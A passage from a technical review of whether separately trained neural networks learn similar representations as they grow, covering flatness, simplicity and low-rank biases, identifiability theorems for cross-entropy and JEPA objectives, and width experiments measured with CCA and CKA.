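The model with the lowest loss had the least useful representation. This is direct evidence that predictions don't determine representations in a transformer. The difference is also more than a stretch, because an ideal linear probe can undo any invertible linear map, so the stretched and plain linear networks would score the same. However, the two trained networks were near the minimum loss, not at it. By the earlier bound on disagreement, excess losses of 0.008 and 0.010 nats still allow their predictions to differ by about 13 percentage points on average, so some of the gap between the networks could come from differences in their predictions.

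Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measure flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along each weight. In language modelling, the gradients of individual examples do not vanish near the optimum, because even a perfect model cannot predict the next word with certainty. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting noise moves stochastic gradient descent along the set of minima toward flatter ones.

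This is closely related to the penalty in Ziyin and Chuang's model. For a perfect predictor trained with cross-entropy, the average squared gradient equals the trace of the Hessian, so penalizing one penalizes the other. In the diagonal example, which uses squared error, the two are proportional, and the trace is 16 for the plain network and about 408 for the stretched one. The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface and that training has already reached it. Their experiments used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's steps and applies weight decay, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

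The measurements nevertheless fit the explanation. The adversarially trained network had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary one. When Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had stopped falling, the trace kept falling and the probes improved. Among transformers with more than 9 million parameters on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models got larger, while accuracy on a probing task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. These are correlations, but a proof for a small artificial language of matching brackets supports the link. In that language, many networks predict the missing bracket perfectly, some of them with random features, but the flattest solution counts the brackets, as the later task requires.

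In these experiments, larger models end up at better-organized solutions. The class of large transformers includes the small ones, so it contains the small model's minimum and possibly flatter ones. If it does contain flatter ones, training with the same preference for flatness reaches a flatter minimum in the larger class. This explanation doesn't require larger models to have a stronger bias, as the simplicity bias hypothesis does, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that they have one. However, larger classes need not contain flatter minima. In the linear example, the lowest trace is 16 for every width from two upward.

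The results also don't show that larger models learn similar representations to each other. Liu and colleagues never compared the representations of two large models, and several different minima could be equally flat. Their finding does imply that a small and a large model with the same loss have different representations, which is a problem for any account in which reaching the optimal loss is enough for representations to converge.

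### Whether simplicity depends on size or on architecture

A more direct test of the simplicity bias hypothesis is to vary a network's size and measure how simple its function is. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Neural Redshift* for untrained networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, which gives a greyscale picture of the function when the network has two inputs. They scored the picture's complexity by how much of it is rapid oscillation, what order of polynomial is needed to represent it, and how poorly it compresses. The three scores agreed closely.

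Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions. Width did not affect complexity, and neither did depth in plain ReLU networks. With other activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent or a sine, complexity rose steeply with depth and the size of the weights. Two standard components counteracted this rise. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth, and layer normalization, which rescales each hidden vector to a standard size, removed the effect of large weights. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a network's components bias it toward a particular level of complexity, which need not be low.

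This is evidence against the claim that a bigger model has a stronger bias. Adding width increases what the network can represent but does not change the bias, which corresponds to fixed r and growing N in the calculation above. However, the networks were mostly small. The measurements also concern the functions the networks compute, so two networks that score as equally simple may still have different kernels. Random weights are also an imperfect guide to what training will find, since gradient descent can reach functions that random sampling almost never produces.

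The preferred complexity carried over to trained networks in their experiments. In one task, networks had to predict whether a sum of integers, modulo some number, falls in the lower half of its range. ReLU networks generalized only on the version with the slowest oscillations. On the faster versions, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions solved all the versions once the researchers had tuned the scale of their activations. In a second task, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and either one was enough to predict the target. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the colour, and those with a moderate one relied more on the digit.

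These results complicate the idea that training determines which solution a network reaches. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks with randomly drawn weights generalized well if they happened to fit the training data. On their account, the bias toward simple functions doesn't require gradient descent, because nearly all settings of the weights already give simple functions. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, by contrast, the candidate solutions all compute the same function and the architecture permits them all, but noise in training determines which one is reached. The architecture may therefore strongly influence which function a network learns, while the training algorithm influences which representation it uses to compute that function.

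If the architecture sets the bias, networks with different architectures can learn different solutions from the same data. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) found such a case. They took small colour photographs in two groups and added a fourth channel containing an artificial signal that a linear classifier could use to separate the groups perfectly. A network could solve the task using the photographs, the signal, or both.

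A plain fully connected network always used the linear signal, as a simplicity bias predicts. Two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, used it only when it lay along directions their architecture is sensitive to before training. When it lay along other directions, they ignored it and learned to classify the photographs, even though this solution was more complicated and less accurate on test data. All the networks reached a training loss close to zero. Here the implicit bias leads networks to different solutions instead of similar ones, and the data alone do not determine which features a network will use. The study did not vary the size of a given architecture.

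### Depth and low-rank representations

Simplicity of the representation itself shows a clearer dependence on size. A matrix has low rank if it uses few independent directions. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, a paper that shares three of its researchers with the platonic representation hypothesis, use a continuous version called effective rank. If sᵢ are the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of its main directions, and pᵢ = sᵢ/Σⱼ sⱼ, then

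effective rank = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

This measure is 0.69 for the plain hidden layer diag(1, 1) and 0.30 for the stretched layer diag(10, 1), which makes the stretched layer the simpler one. The gradient penalty, however, favours the plain layer. "Simplicity bias" can therefore refer to tendencies that select opposite solutions.

Huh and colleagues sampled thousands of random networks with layers 32 units wide and between 1 and 16 layers deep. The deeper networks had kernels of lower effective rank, both with and without ReLUs. In the linear networks, extra layers add no new functions, so greater capacity cannot explain the lower rank. The researchers conjecture that low-rank representations fill a larger share of the space of possible weights as depth increases. Optimizers that don't use gradients, including random search, produced the same pattern in linear networks.

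This partly supports the claim that larger networks have a stronger bias, if "larger" means "deeper". But the bias has mixed effects on agreement. When the researchers trained networks of different depths to zero training error on the same task, the effective rank moved toward that of the task but still depended on depth, so the networks had found different solutions. Those with four or eight layers generalized best. In another experiment, very deep networks failed to fit high-rank linear functions that shallow networks learned perfectly, so a strong enough bias can keep training from reaching the optimum. Low rank also does not guarantee a shared kernel, since two rank-one networks can keep different directions.

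Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, find that stochastic gradient descent lowers the rank of the weight matrices more strongly with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger weight decay. The effect requires weight decay, and their analysis covers networks of any width or depth. If larger models are trained with different settings, a change in rank with size may therefore reflect those settings.

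*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) isolates the effect of depth by leaving out weight decay and batch noise. It studies classifiers near the end of training, when they often show neural collapse, in which all images of a class move to a single point and the points for the K classes spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Four classes, for example, form a regular tetrahedron. The model has L linear layers on top of features that training can place freely. Its cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and it can do so with many arrangements of the classes, so in the limit the loss favours none of them.

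Earlier work had shown that neural collapse is the only stable outcome with one layer, so every run should reach the same kernel. Garrod and colleagues prove that other outcomes are also stable with two layers and at least six classes, or with three or more layers and at least four classes. Neural collapse is still stable in these cases, but some of the other outcomes have a larger margin between the right class and the others for a given total size of the weights, which is the criterion that gradient flow implicitly optimizes.

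The better arrangements have low rank because low rank allows larger outputs, and larger outputs mean a lower loss once all the images are on the correct side. If every matrix in the product has size 1, neural collapse gives outputs of size (K − 1)^(−L/2), while an arrangement that uses r equally strong directions gives r^(−L/2). With ten classes, two directions give outputs 9.5 times larger than neural collapse does when L = 3, and about 1,850 times larger when L = 10. In experiments with ten classes and five starting points per depth, the effective rank of the trained network's outputs fell steadily as layers were added.

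In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement places the classes at equal distances around a circle. A stronger bias toward low rank can leave more ways for two runs to disagree. Neural collapse has a single kernel because every pair of classes is equally far apart. On a circle, some pairs are closer than others, and the theorem does not fix the order of the classes. Four classes can form a square in three ways, depending on which class is opposite which, and ten classes have 181,440 possible orders. With one point per class, two squares with different orders have a CKA of only 0.5. In real data, the similarity between classes might favour some orders, but in this model all classes are interchangeable.

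Width has the opposite effect to depth. Garrod and colleagues prove that greater width favours solutions of higher rank, and that in sufficiently wide networks with random starting weights, early training moves toward neural collapse. They offer this as one reason practical networks show neural collapse even though depth works against it. They also suspect that low-rank solutions generalize worse, because they increase confidence but separate the classes less well. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, however, associate low rank with good generalization on natural data.

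For this kind of classifier, the capacity hypothesis could therefore hold for width but fail for depth. Widening the network steers training toward an arrangement with one kernel, while deepening it makes arrangements with other kernels available. Even if widening leads networks to similar representations, the similarity is limited, because under neural collapse the last layer's kernel records only which images share a label.

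## Whether the training objective singles out one representation

An implicit bias can only select among representations that minimize the loss equally well. If the loss has a single optimal representation, every run that minimizes the loss reaches it, regardless of the training algorithm or how many weight settings produce it. The three views first disagree on whether the loss has a single optimal representation. Theorems now establish which representations are optimal for several common objectives, and the results differ by loss.

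### Identical predictions

Most classifiers and language models compute probabilities in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) in its last hidden layer and stores a vector g(y) for each possible answer y. The logit of an answer is the inner product of the two vectors, and

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a uniqueness result for such models. If two of them give identical probabilities for every input, and their answer vectors are varied enough, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This property is linear identifiability.

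The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two answers a and b cancels the sum, so

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

A second model with the same probabilities has the same value on the left, so its own vectors f′ and g′ must give the same inner product. If the hidden layer has M units, choose M pairs of answers. Put the first model's difference vectors g(a) − g(b) in the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's in L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input, and if both matrices are invertible,

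f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for all inputs. In effect, the probabilities provide M measurements of the hidden vector, which are enough to determine it once the answer vectors are known.

The capacity argument lacked this kind of link between outputs and representations. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) suggests that results establishing such a link could explain the platonic representation hypothesis. It also notes that Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the variables that generated the data.

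The guarantee is weaker than a shared kernel, because A can be a stretch. Multiplying a model's first hidden coordinate by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every answer vector by ten changes no probabilities. Canonical correlation analysis still gives the original and rescaled models a score of 1, but their nearest neighbours can differ, as they did in the earlier linear networks. The contrastive learner of Huh and colleagues can't be rescaled this way, because it has no separate answer vectors to undo the stretch.

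The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four published sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. This fits the theory, although the theorem does not strictly apply, because it requires models of equal width and these four differ in width. To compare them despite this, the researchers used only the leading principal components.

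### More answers than units

The proof requires M linearly independent difference vectors, where M is the width of the layer. This is called the diversity condition. K answers provide at most K − 1 independent differences, so K must be at least M + 1.

With two answers and two hidden units, the condition fails. There is only one difference vector, say (1, 0), so the second hidden coordinate never affects the probabilities, and two models with identical outputs can have any values there. In general, a layer with M units and K answers has at least M − (K − 1) such free directions when M exceeds K − 1. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer and chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its outputs leave at least 1,049 directions unconstrained. Language models typically have more answers than hidden units. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 units and a vocabulary of about 50,000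 tokens. Roeder and colleagues call the condition mild for such models, because randomly initialized answer vectors are almost never linearly dependent.

A larger model usually has a wider last layer, so increasing the size of a classifier with a fixed set of labels can remove the guarantee. The layer can also be too narrow, because representing every possible set of probabilities for K answers can take K − 1 dimensions. A language model whose last layer has far fewer units than its vocabulary has tokens may therefore be unable to match the true distribution, and two such models could learn different approximations to it. Only a width of exactly K − 1 both satisfies the diversity condition and lets the model represent every target distribution.

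### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two networks' probabilities does not guarantee that their representations are nearly equal.

Two networks, each with two hidden units and four possible answers, show why the training objective need not single out one representation. Network A places its pictures of cats, dogs, ships and trucks at equal distances around a circle, in that order. Network B swaps the dogs and the ships. In both networks, each answer vector points toward its own cluster and has length ρ. Cats are opposite ships in A but opposite dogs in B. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because a linear map keeps opposite points opposite.

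At ρ = 3, both networks assign a 91% probability to "cat" when shown a picture of a cat. Network A gives 4.5% to "dog" and 0.2% to "ship", network B gives the reverse, and the KL divergence is 0.13 nats. At ρ = 10, both give "cat" 99.99%, and the divergence falls to 0.0005 nats. The hidden vectors have not moved, and their mean canonical correlation is 0.5 at both lengths. The KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so a disagreement over which unlikely answer comes second adds very little to it. But the position of a cluster relative to the others depends on these small probabilities.

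Nielsen and colleagues follow the same steps in the general construction, starting from a model whose answer vectors all have length ρ and whose hidden vectors are each closest in angle to the right answer's vector. They create a second model by permuting the answer vectors and moving each cluster of hidden vectors with its answer, preserving the cluster's lengths and angles. As ρ grows, both models assign probabilities approaching 1 to the same answers and the divergence between them tends to zero, but the hidden vectors do not change. For a suitable permutation, no linear map relates the two models' hidden vectors. This construction requires at least two more answers than hidden units, and a separate one covers the case of exactly one more.

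They simulated a pair of this kind and obtained:

| Length ρ of answer vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 0.9996 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 0.9998 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 0.9995 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 0.9998 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.9999 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.9998 |

The dissimilarity in the last column is Nielsen and colleagues' own measure. They standardize the coordinates, pair up the directions in which the two representations vary together most, and subtract the average covariance of these pairs from 1. The divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold, but the dissimilarity stays close to its maximum of 1.

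As a corollary, if every input in a data set has one correct label, two models can both bring their cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that are far from linearly related. No network reaches a cross-entropy of exactly zero on such data, because a probability of 1 requires infinite logits. Linear identifiability therefore never applies, however large the network is. Real text, by contrast, often has several possible next words, so a best set of probabilities exists. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that only a few next tokens are usually plausible, and the thousands of implausible ones allow the same kind of difference between representations.

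### Two image classifiers with the same loss

The theorem shows that such pairs exist but does not show that training produces them. To look for them in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They narrowed the last hidden layer to two units so they could plot it.

Some features recurred in every run, such as trucks and automobiles being neighbours, but the positions of other clusters varied. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

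This pair shows that training can reach different representations at the same loss. It doesn't show that networks with nearly identical predictions can have different representations, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, more than in the first row of the table. The networks were about equally good on average but gave clearly different probabilities for individual pictures. Nielsen and colleagues describe the mechanism as analogous to the one in their proof. That is fair for the exchanged clusters, but part of the difference between these representations may reflect the difference between the outputs.

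### Distances that do limit dissimilarity

Since the trouble comes from small probabilities, a better distance has to compare logarithms, where the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% is as large as the difference between 100% and 1%. Nielsen and colleagues define a log-likelihood variance distance on this principle. For an answer y and a reference answer y₀, its main ingredient is the standard deviation, over inputs x, of

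log p(y | x)/s − log p′(y | x)/s′.

Here s is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) in the first model, and s′ is the same quantity in the second. The distance is the largest value over all answers but one, and over a matching quantity with inputs and answers swapped. Two more terms with a very small weight make it a metric. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

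If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the width of the layer. Because the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, this bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two units but 0.00065 for the 768 units of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the theorem does not constrain their dissimilarity. Nielsen and colleagues report that the bound is loose and expect that a tighter one exists.

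In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. They shift each model's logits to average zero and take the mean squared difference d² between the two lists. For two representations of width M,

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along their M-th principal direction. In the four-cluster example, d² = 2ρ² and μ = ρ². As ρ grows, the logits move further apart although the KL divergence shrinks. The bound is then 0 for every ρ, which is consistent with the actual value of 0.5.

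The follow-up also shows how far a small KL divergence can help. If both models give every answer a probability of at least τ, then

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million, and real models give many tokens far smaller probabilities. The researchers conclude that the resulting guarantee is too weak for practical use. They also show that the dependence on τ can be improved by at most logarithmic factors, at least for a closely related divergence.

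They tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher. Some students minimized the KL divergence and others the difference in logits. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and 50 hidden units, the two kinds of student had nearly the same accuracy, 48% and 49%, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the logit students. With 10 hidden units and pictures of birds, linear classifiers could hardly recover attributes such as crest colour from the KL students, although the teacher had encoded them.

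These experiments show that the problem isn't limited to two-dimensional layers. The comparison is harder to interpret on the bird pictures and a synthetic task, because there the logit students also had lower KL divergence from the teacher, so they matched its predictions better by both measures. Ordinary training also provides labels or text rather than a teacher's logits, so it can't use the better loss.

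### Wider hidden layers

The number of hidden units before the last layer does not appear in any of these theorems. Nielsen and colleagues tested its effect using a small artificial task. Each input was a point in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution, and its label depended on which slice of the plane it fell into, with opposite slices sharing a label. There were 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. The networks had three fully connected layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, followed by a two-dimensional representation. The researchers trained networks of each width from twenty random seeds and kept those with accuracy above 90%.

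Wider networks learned distributions that were closer in log-likelihood variance distance, and their representations were more similar. Both the average distance and its spread between pairs fell with width. The capacity hypothesis predicts this result, and representation size did not cause it, since the last layer always had two units. Better training might explain part of the result. With six labels, only 16 of the 20 narrowest networks passed the accuracy threshold, compared with all 20 of the widest, and networks that passed could still differ in loss.

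The two-dimensional representation limits the result more seriously. In a plane, clusters almost have to lie around a circle, and two networks differ mainly in the order of the clusters, as in the circular arrangements that Garrod and colleagues studied. A third dimension would let four clusters form a tetrahedron, where the order makes no difference, so extra dimensions can remove the disagreement that this experiment measures. They can also add directions in which networks differ, and the 2Mε bound becomes weaker as M grows. The experiment does not show which effect is larger in a layer with hundreds of units.

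An earlier experiment by Roeder and colleagues partly fills this gap. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top part of a photograph with the bottom part, using a 64-dimensional representation and hidden layers of 64 to 8,192 units. Averaged over five pairs per setting, the mean canonical correlation between the two trained networks rose with hidden-layer width and, in a separate test, with the amount of data. Because canonical correlation is unchanged by invertible linear maps, the rise does not show whether the kernels also became more alike.

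### An objective that fixes the kernel

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns without labels. It receives positive pairs, such as two crops of one photograph, and learns to predict the vector of one from the vector of the other. A second term in the loss prevents collapse, in which every input gets the same vector. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem for an idealized JEPA.

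They assume a world with finitely many states z and, like Huh and colleagues, observations in each modality that correspond one-to-one with those states. Encoders for different modalities train separately, but states z and z′ form a positive pair with the same probability π(z, z′) in every modality. Since one-to-one observations only rename the states, all the encoders minimize the same loss. If its minimizer is unique up to rotation, the encoders all learn the same representation up to rotation, and their kernels match.

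The theorem assumes uniqueness, and a separate proposition supplies it for one kind of JEPA. The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors of a positive pair, and the anti-collapse term requires whitening: every coordinate must have mean 0 and variance 1, and different coordinates must be uncorrelated. A stretch would violate this requirement, so of all the linear maps only rotations and reflections remain. Let p(z) be the frequency of state z, and form the matrix with entries

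K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z) p(z′)).

Its largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to a constant function, which whitening excludes. The others are μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …. The lowest possible loss for a k-dimensional representation is 2Σ(1 − μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k. The representation that achieves this loss is unique up to rotation if the spectral gap, μₖ − μₖ₊₁, is greater than zero. Its coordinates are the leading eigenvectors, rescaled by the frequencies of the states. They are closely related to the functions that Zhai and colleagues identified for other objectives.

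Suppose rain, drizzle and sun are equally frequent. A rain observation is paired with rain 60% of the time, drizzle 30% and sun 10%. A drizzle observation is paired with drizzle 60% of the time, rain 30% and sun 10%. A sun observation is paired with sun 80% of the time, and with rain and drizzle 10% each. The matrix of these probabilities has eigenvalues 1, 0.7 and 0.3. A one-dimensional JEPA has a unique optimum apart from its sign, which maps rain and drizzle to 0.71 and sun to −1.41. An image encoder and a text encoder that both reach this optimum will agree up to sign.

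The gap also limits how far an encoder with near-minimal loss can be from the optimal representation. If its loss exceeds the minimum by e, the same eigenvalues imply that its average squared distance from that representation, after the best rotation, is at most e divided by the gap. In the weather example the gap is 0.4, so an excess loss of 0.04 allows a squared distance of at most 0.1. With this objective, a larger network that brings the loss closer to its minimum must therefore also bring the representation closer to the shared one. Cross-entropy with separate answer vectors gives no comparable guarantee.

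Balestriero and LeCun consider a different departure from the ideal, in which the positive pairs of two modalities do not match exactly. They bound the distance between the two optimal representations by the difference between the two matrices K, divided by the gap. The bound held in all 300 random worlds they generated. They also show that next-word prediction has the form of a JEPA in which each positive pair is a passage and its continuation. They find that this objective fixes the representation at best up to an invertible linear map, which agrees with Roeder and colleagues.

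### Pairs from the same scene

Balestriero and LeCun recommend "good views", meaning two observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photograph. In a November 2026 reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li points out that such views eliminate the spectral gap. If every observation determines its state and both observations in a pair show the same state, then rain is always paired with rain, drizzle with drizzle and sun with sun. K is then the identity matrix, and all its eigenvalues are 1.

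The weather example confirms the objection. With same-state pairs, the solutions (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (1.22, −1.22, 0) both satisfy the whitening condition and have a loss of zero. The first encoder separates sun from wet weather and the second separates rain from drizzle. They are uncorrelated, so the CKA between them is 0. Li proves that such uncorrelated solutions exist whenever the number of states is at least 2k + 1. For 60 states and 8 dimensions, the set of optimal solutions has dimension 436, and rotations of a single solution account for only 28 of those dimensions. The solution is unique up to rotation only if the representation has one dimension fewer than there are states, and its kernel then depends only on whether two states are the same.

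The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the theorem false. Li accepts the implication but disputes that its premise can be true for same-state pairs. Balestriero and LeCun's formal definition also allows pairs of different but related states, as in the first weather example, where the gap exists. But their abstract and most of their examples describe two observations of one scene. Even without a gap, such pairs force the encoder to ignore the wording of a caption, because the loss is zero only if all captions of a scene get the same vector. The pairs don't determine which properties of the scene the encoder keeps.

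The experiments also fall outside the idealized model because a caption conveys only part of a picture, as both papers acknowledge. This loss of information can restore the gap. Suppose rain is captioned "rain" half the time and "wet weather" the other half, and drizzle is captioned "drizzle" or "wet weather" equally often. The shared caption links the two states, and the eigenvalues for the text encoder become 1 and 0.5. By a theorem in Li's reply, a one-dimensional text encoder then has a unique optimum, which separates sun from wet weather. But an image encoder that always receives the exact state still has no gap and may separate rain from drizzle instead. Lossy observations can make each modality's representation unique without making the two the same.

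The experiments also use a variant called LeJEPA, which pushes the vectors toward a normal distribution instead of only whitening them. Balestriero and LeCun do not prove uniqueness for this variant, and they state that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Li cites a concurrent note by Xu with counterexamples for this softer objective, in which every optimal encoder can keep information about the wording.

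The measurements are still evidence of how the objective affects representations. Balestriero and LeCun trained three text encoders of the same size on the same captions and compared each with a separately trained image encoder. The mKNN score was 0.062 when the positive pair was two captions of one image, 0.047 when it was two damaged copies of one caption, and 0.042 with next-word prediction. Chance was 0.010. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on a much larger collection of web texts, averaged 0.184 with the image model DINOv2 on the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used. Next-word prediction with the same encoder and texts reached 0.111, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, reached 0.154.

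The comparison with Qwen favours the JEPA less than it appears to. An image captioner wrote most of the web texts, so they carry information from a model that had learned from images and text together. When the researchers replaced these captions with paraphrases of the original text in a smaller run, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. A further seed with a different setting reached only 0.121 on the large collection. Comparing objectives on identical texts avoids the caption problem, and the choice of objective had a large effect in that comparison. Encoder size had little effect. With the JEPA objective, encoders of 33 and 109 million parameters scored 0.108 and 0.109 on the texts of about 2 million images, and 0.125 and 0.116 on those of 50 million.

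### The part left for capacity

The capacity hypothesis follows from the loss alone only if networks' representations become more alike as the loss approaches its minimum. This happens in the whitened JEPA when there is a spectral gap. Larger networks then help in the way Huh and colleagues describe, by getting closer to one optimum, but the gap depends on the positive pairs and extra capacity cannot create it.

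In classifiers and language models, the exact optimum would determine only the last hidden layer, and only up to a linear map. In practice, even this guarantee is lost near the optimum. The earlier bound of √(2ε) still keeps the probabilities of two good models close, but the arrangement of their hidden vectors depends on the log-probabilities of unlikely answers, which the loss hardly affects. Wider networks nevertheless agreed more in the experiments of Nielsen and Roeder, so something other than the loss must explain at least part of that agreement. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the inductive biases of larger models explain it.

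Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem for the layers before the last. Without further constraints, the training objective does not single out one representation in these layers, as the stretched linear network showed. A bias such as the one gradient noise creates could still favor some of the equally optimal representations over others. Any agreement in these layers is therefore evidence about architecture, data and training more than about the existence of a single optimum.

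## Whether separately trained networks grow more alike with size

If capacity itself causes networks to share representations, larger networks should have more similar representations when the data, objective and training settings stay the same. Researchers came closest to making this comparison in some of the oldest experiments on the question. They trained image classifiers of one width from several random seeds, measured how similar the networks' representations were, and repeated this at other widths.

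### Wider networks from different seeds

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the width of every layer by a factor between 0.25 and 7, so the last convolutional layer had between 128 and 3,584 units. Networks in the wider groups had much more similar representations.

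The lottery ticket hypothesis had given researchers a reason to expect separately trained networks to grow more alike with size. It holds that large networks train well because they are more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. If so, two large networks might also be more likely than two small ones to contain the same subnetwork. The capacity hypothesis similarly argues that larger networks are more likely to find an optimal representation, and therefore to share it.

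Their score is a weighted form of canonical correlation. A plain average treats all the matched directions as equally important, although many of them keep changing after a network's performance has stopped improving. The weighted version is

distance = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ,

where ρᵢ is the correlation along the i-th pair of directions and αᵢ is the share of the layer's activity that the direction accounts for. If two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 and account for 80% and 20% of the activity, the weighted similarity is 0.74, while the plain average is 0.5. To keep layer size from affecting the result, the researchers compared 128 randomly chosen units from each network. They note that this should, if anything, make the wide networks look less alike, because the sample leaves out more of their units.

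The wider networks were also better classifiers. Across pairs of networks, test accuracy and distance had a correlation of −0.96, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the networks agreed more because they were wider or because they had learned the task better.

In two other experiments, Morcos and colleagues found that similarity varied even when network size was fixed. In the first, they trained one group of networks on the correct labels and another on a fixed set of random labels, until both had a training loss near zero. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled each other more than those trained on random labels did. The networks trained on random labels were no more similar to each other than to the ones trained on correct labels.

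They also trained 200 networks of one architecture with various learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, although all had similar training losses. Data and training settings can therefore change how similar networks are without a change in capacity. Using the same learning rate at every width doesn't fully remove this influence, since one rate can affect narrow and wide networks differently.

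Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width comparison with CKA, which does better than the weighted score on a simpler task. Given a layer in one network, the most similar layer in a network trained from another seed should be the one at the same position. It was in 99.3% of cases with CKA and 11.1% with the weighted score. With CKA, similarity again rose with width and approached 1, first in the early layers and then in the later ones. Since stretching a representation changes its CKA, this is evidence that the kernels themselves became more alike.

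Separately trained networks may share only a small part of their representations. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared about ten directions in the 64-unit layer just before the output. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, so the shared directions may mainly encode which class each image belongs to.

Wide networks can also resemble each other without having learned anything. In a layer of m units with random weights wⱼ and activation function φ, each entry of the kernel, divided by the width, is an average:

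K(x, x′)/m = (1/m) Σⱼ φ(wⱼ·x) φ(wⱼ·x′).

Two such layers with independent weights give slightly different averages, and the typical difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so making the layers a hundred times as wide cuts it to a tenth. Morcos and colleagues mention a related result, in which the units of an infinitely wide network act as independent draws from one distribution over functions, so the distance between two networks goes to zero. Some of the rise in similarity with width could come from this averaging rather than from finding an optimal representation.

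### Narrow networks and the solution they share

Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. This result fits the capacity hypothesis less well. If narrow networks were imperfect copies of what the widest network learned, each with its own errors, they should be more similar to the widest network than to each other.

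The size of the effect follows from the definition of CKA, which is the cosine of the angle between two centred kernels, each treated as one long vector. Suppose every narrow network has a CKA of 0.8 with the widest one, and the rest of its kernel is independent error. Two narrow networks then have a CKA of 0.8² = 0.64, so each is closer to the widest network than to the other. To be closer to each other than to the widest network, they must share a component that it lacks. If that component has size 0.5, their CKA rises to 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89.

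Narrow networks therefore seem to converge on a shared solution that differs from that of wider networks, as the Bayesian version of the capacity argument predicts for model classes too small to contain the truth.

This also limits what can be learned by comparing networks trained from different seeds. According to the capacity argument, small models disagree because their hypothesis classes differ. But two networks that differ only in their seed have the same hypothesis class, so both can represent the best approximation in it. They could still disagree if several approximations were equally good. Otherwise, wide networks must agree more because training reaches similar solutions more reliably, or because of averaging over more units.

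### Layers that differ from seed to seed

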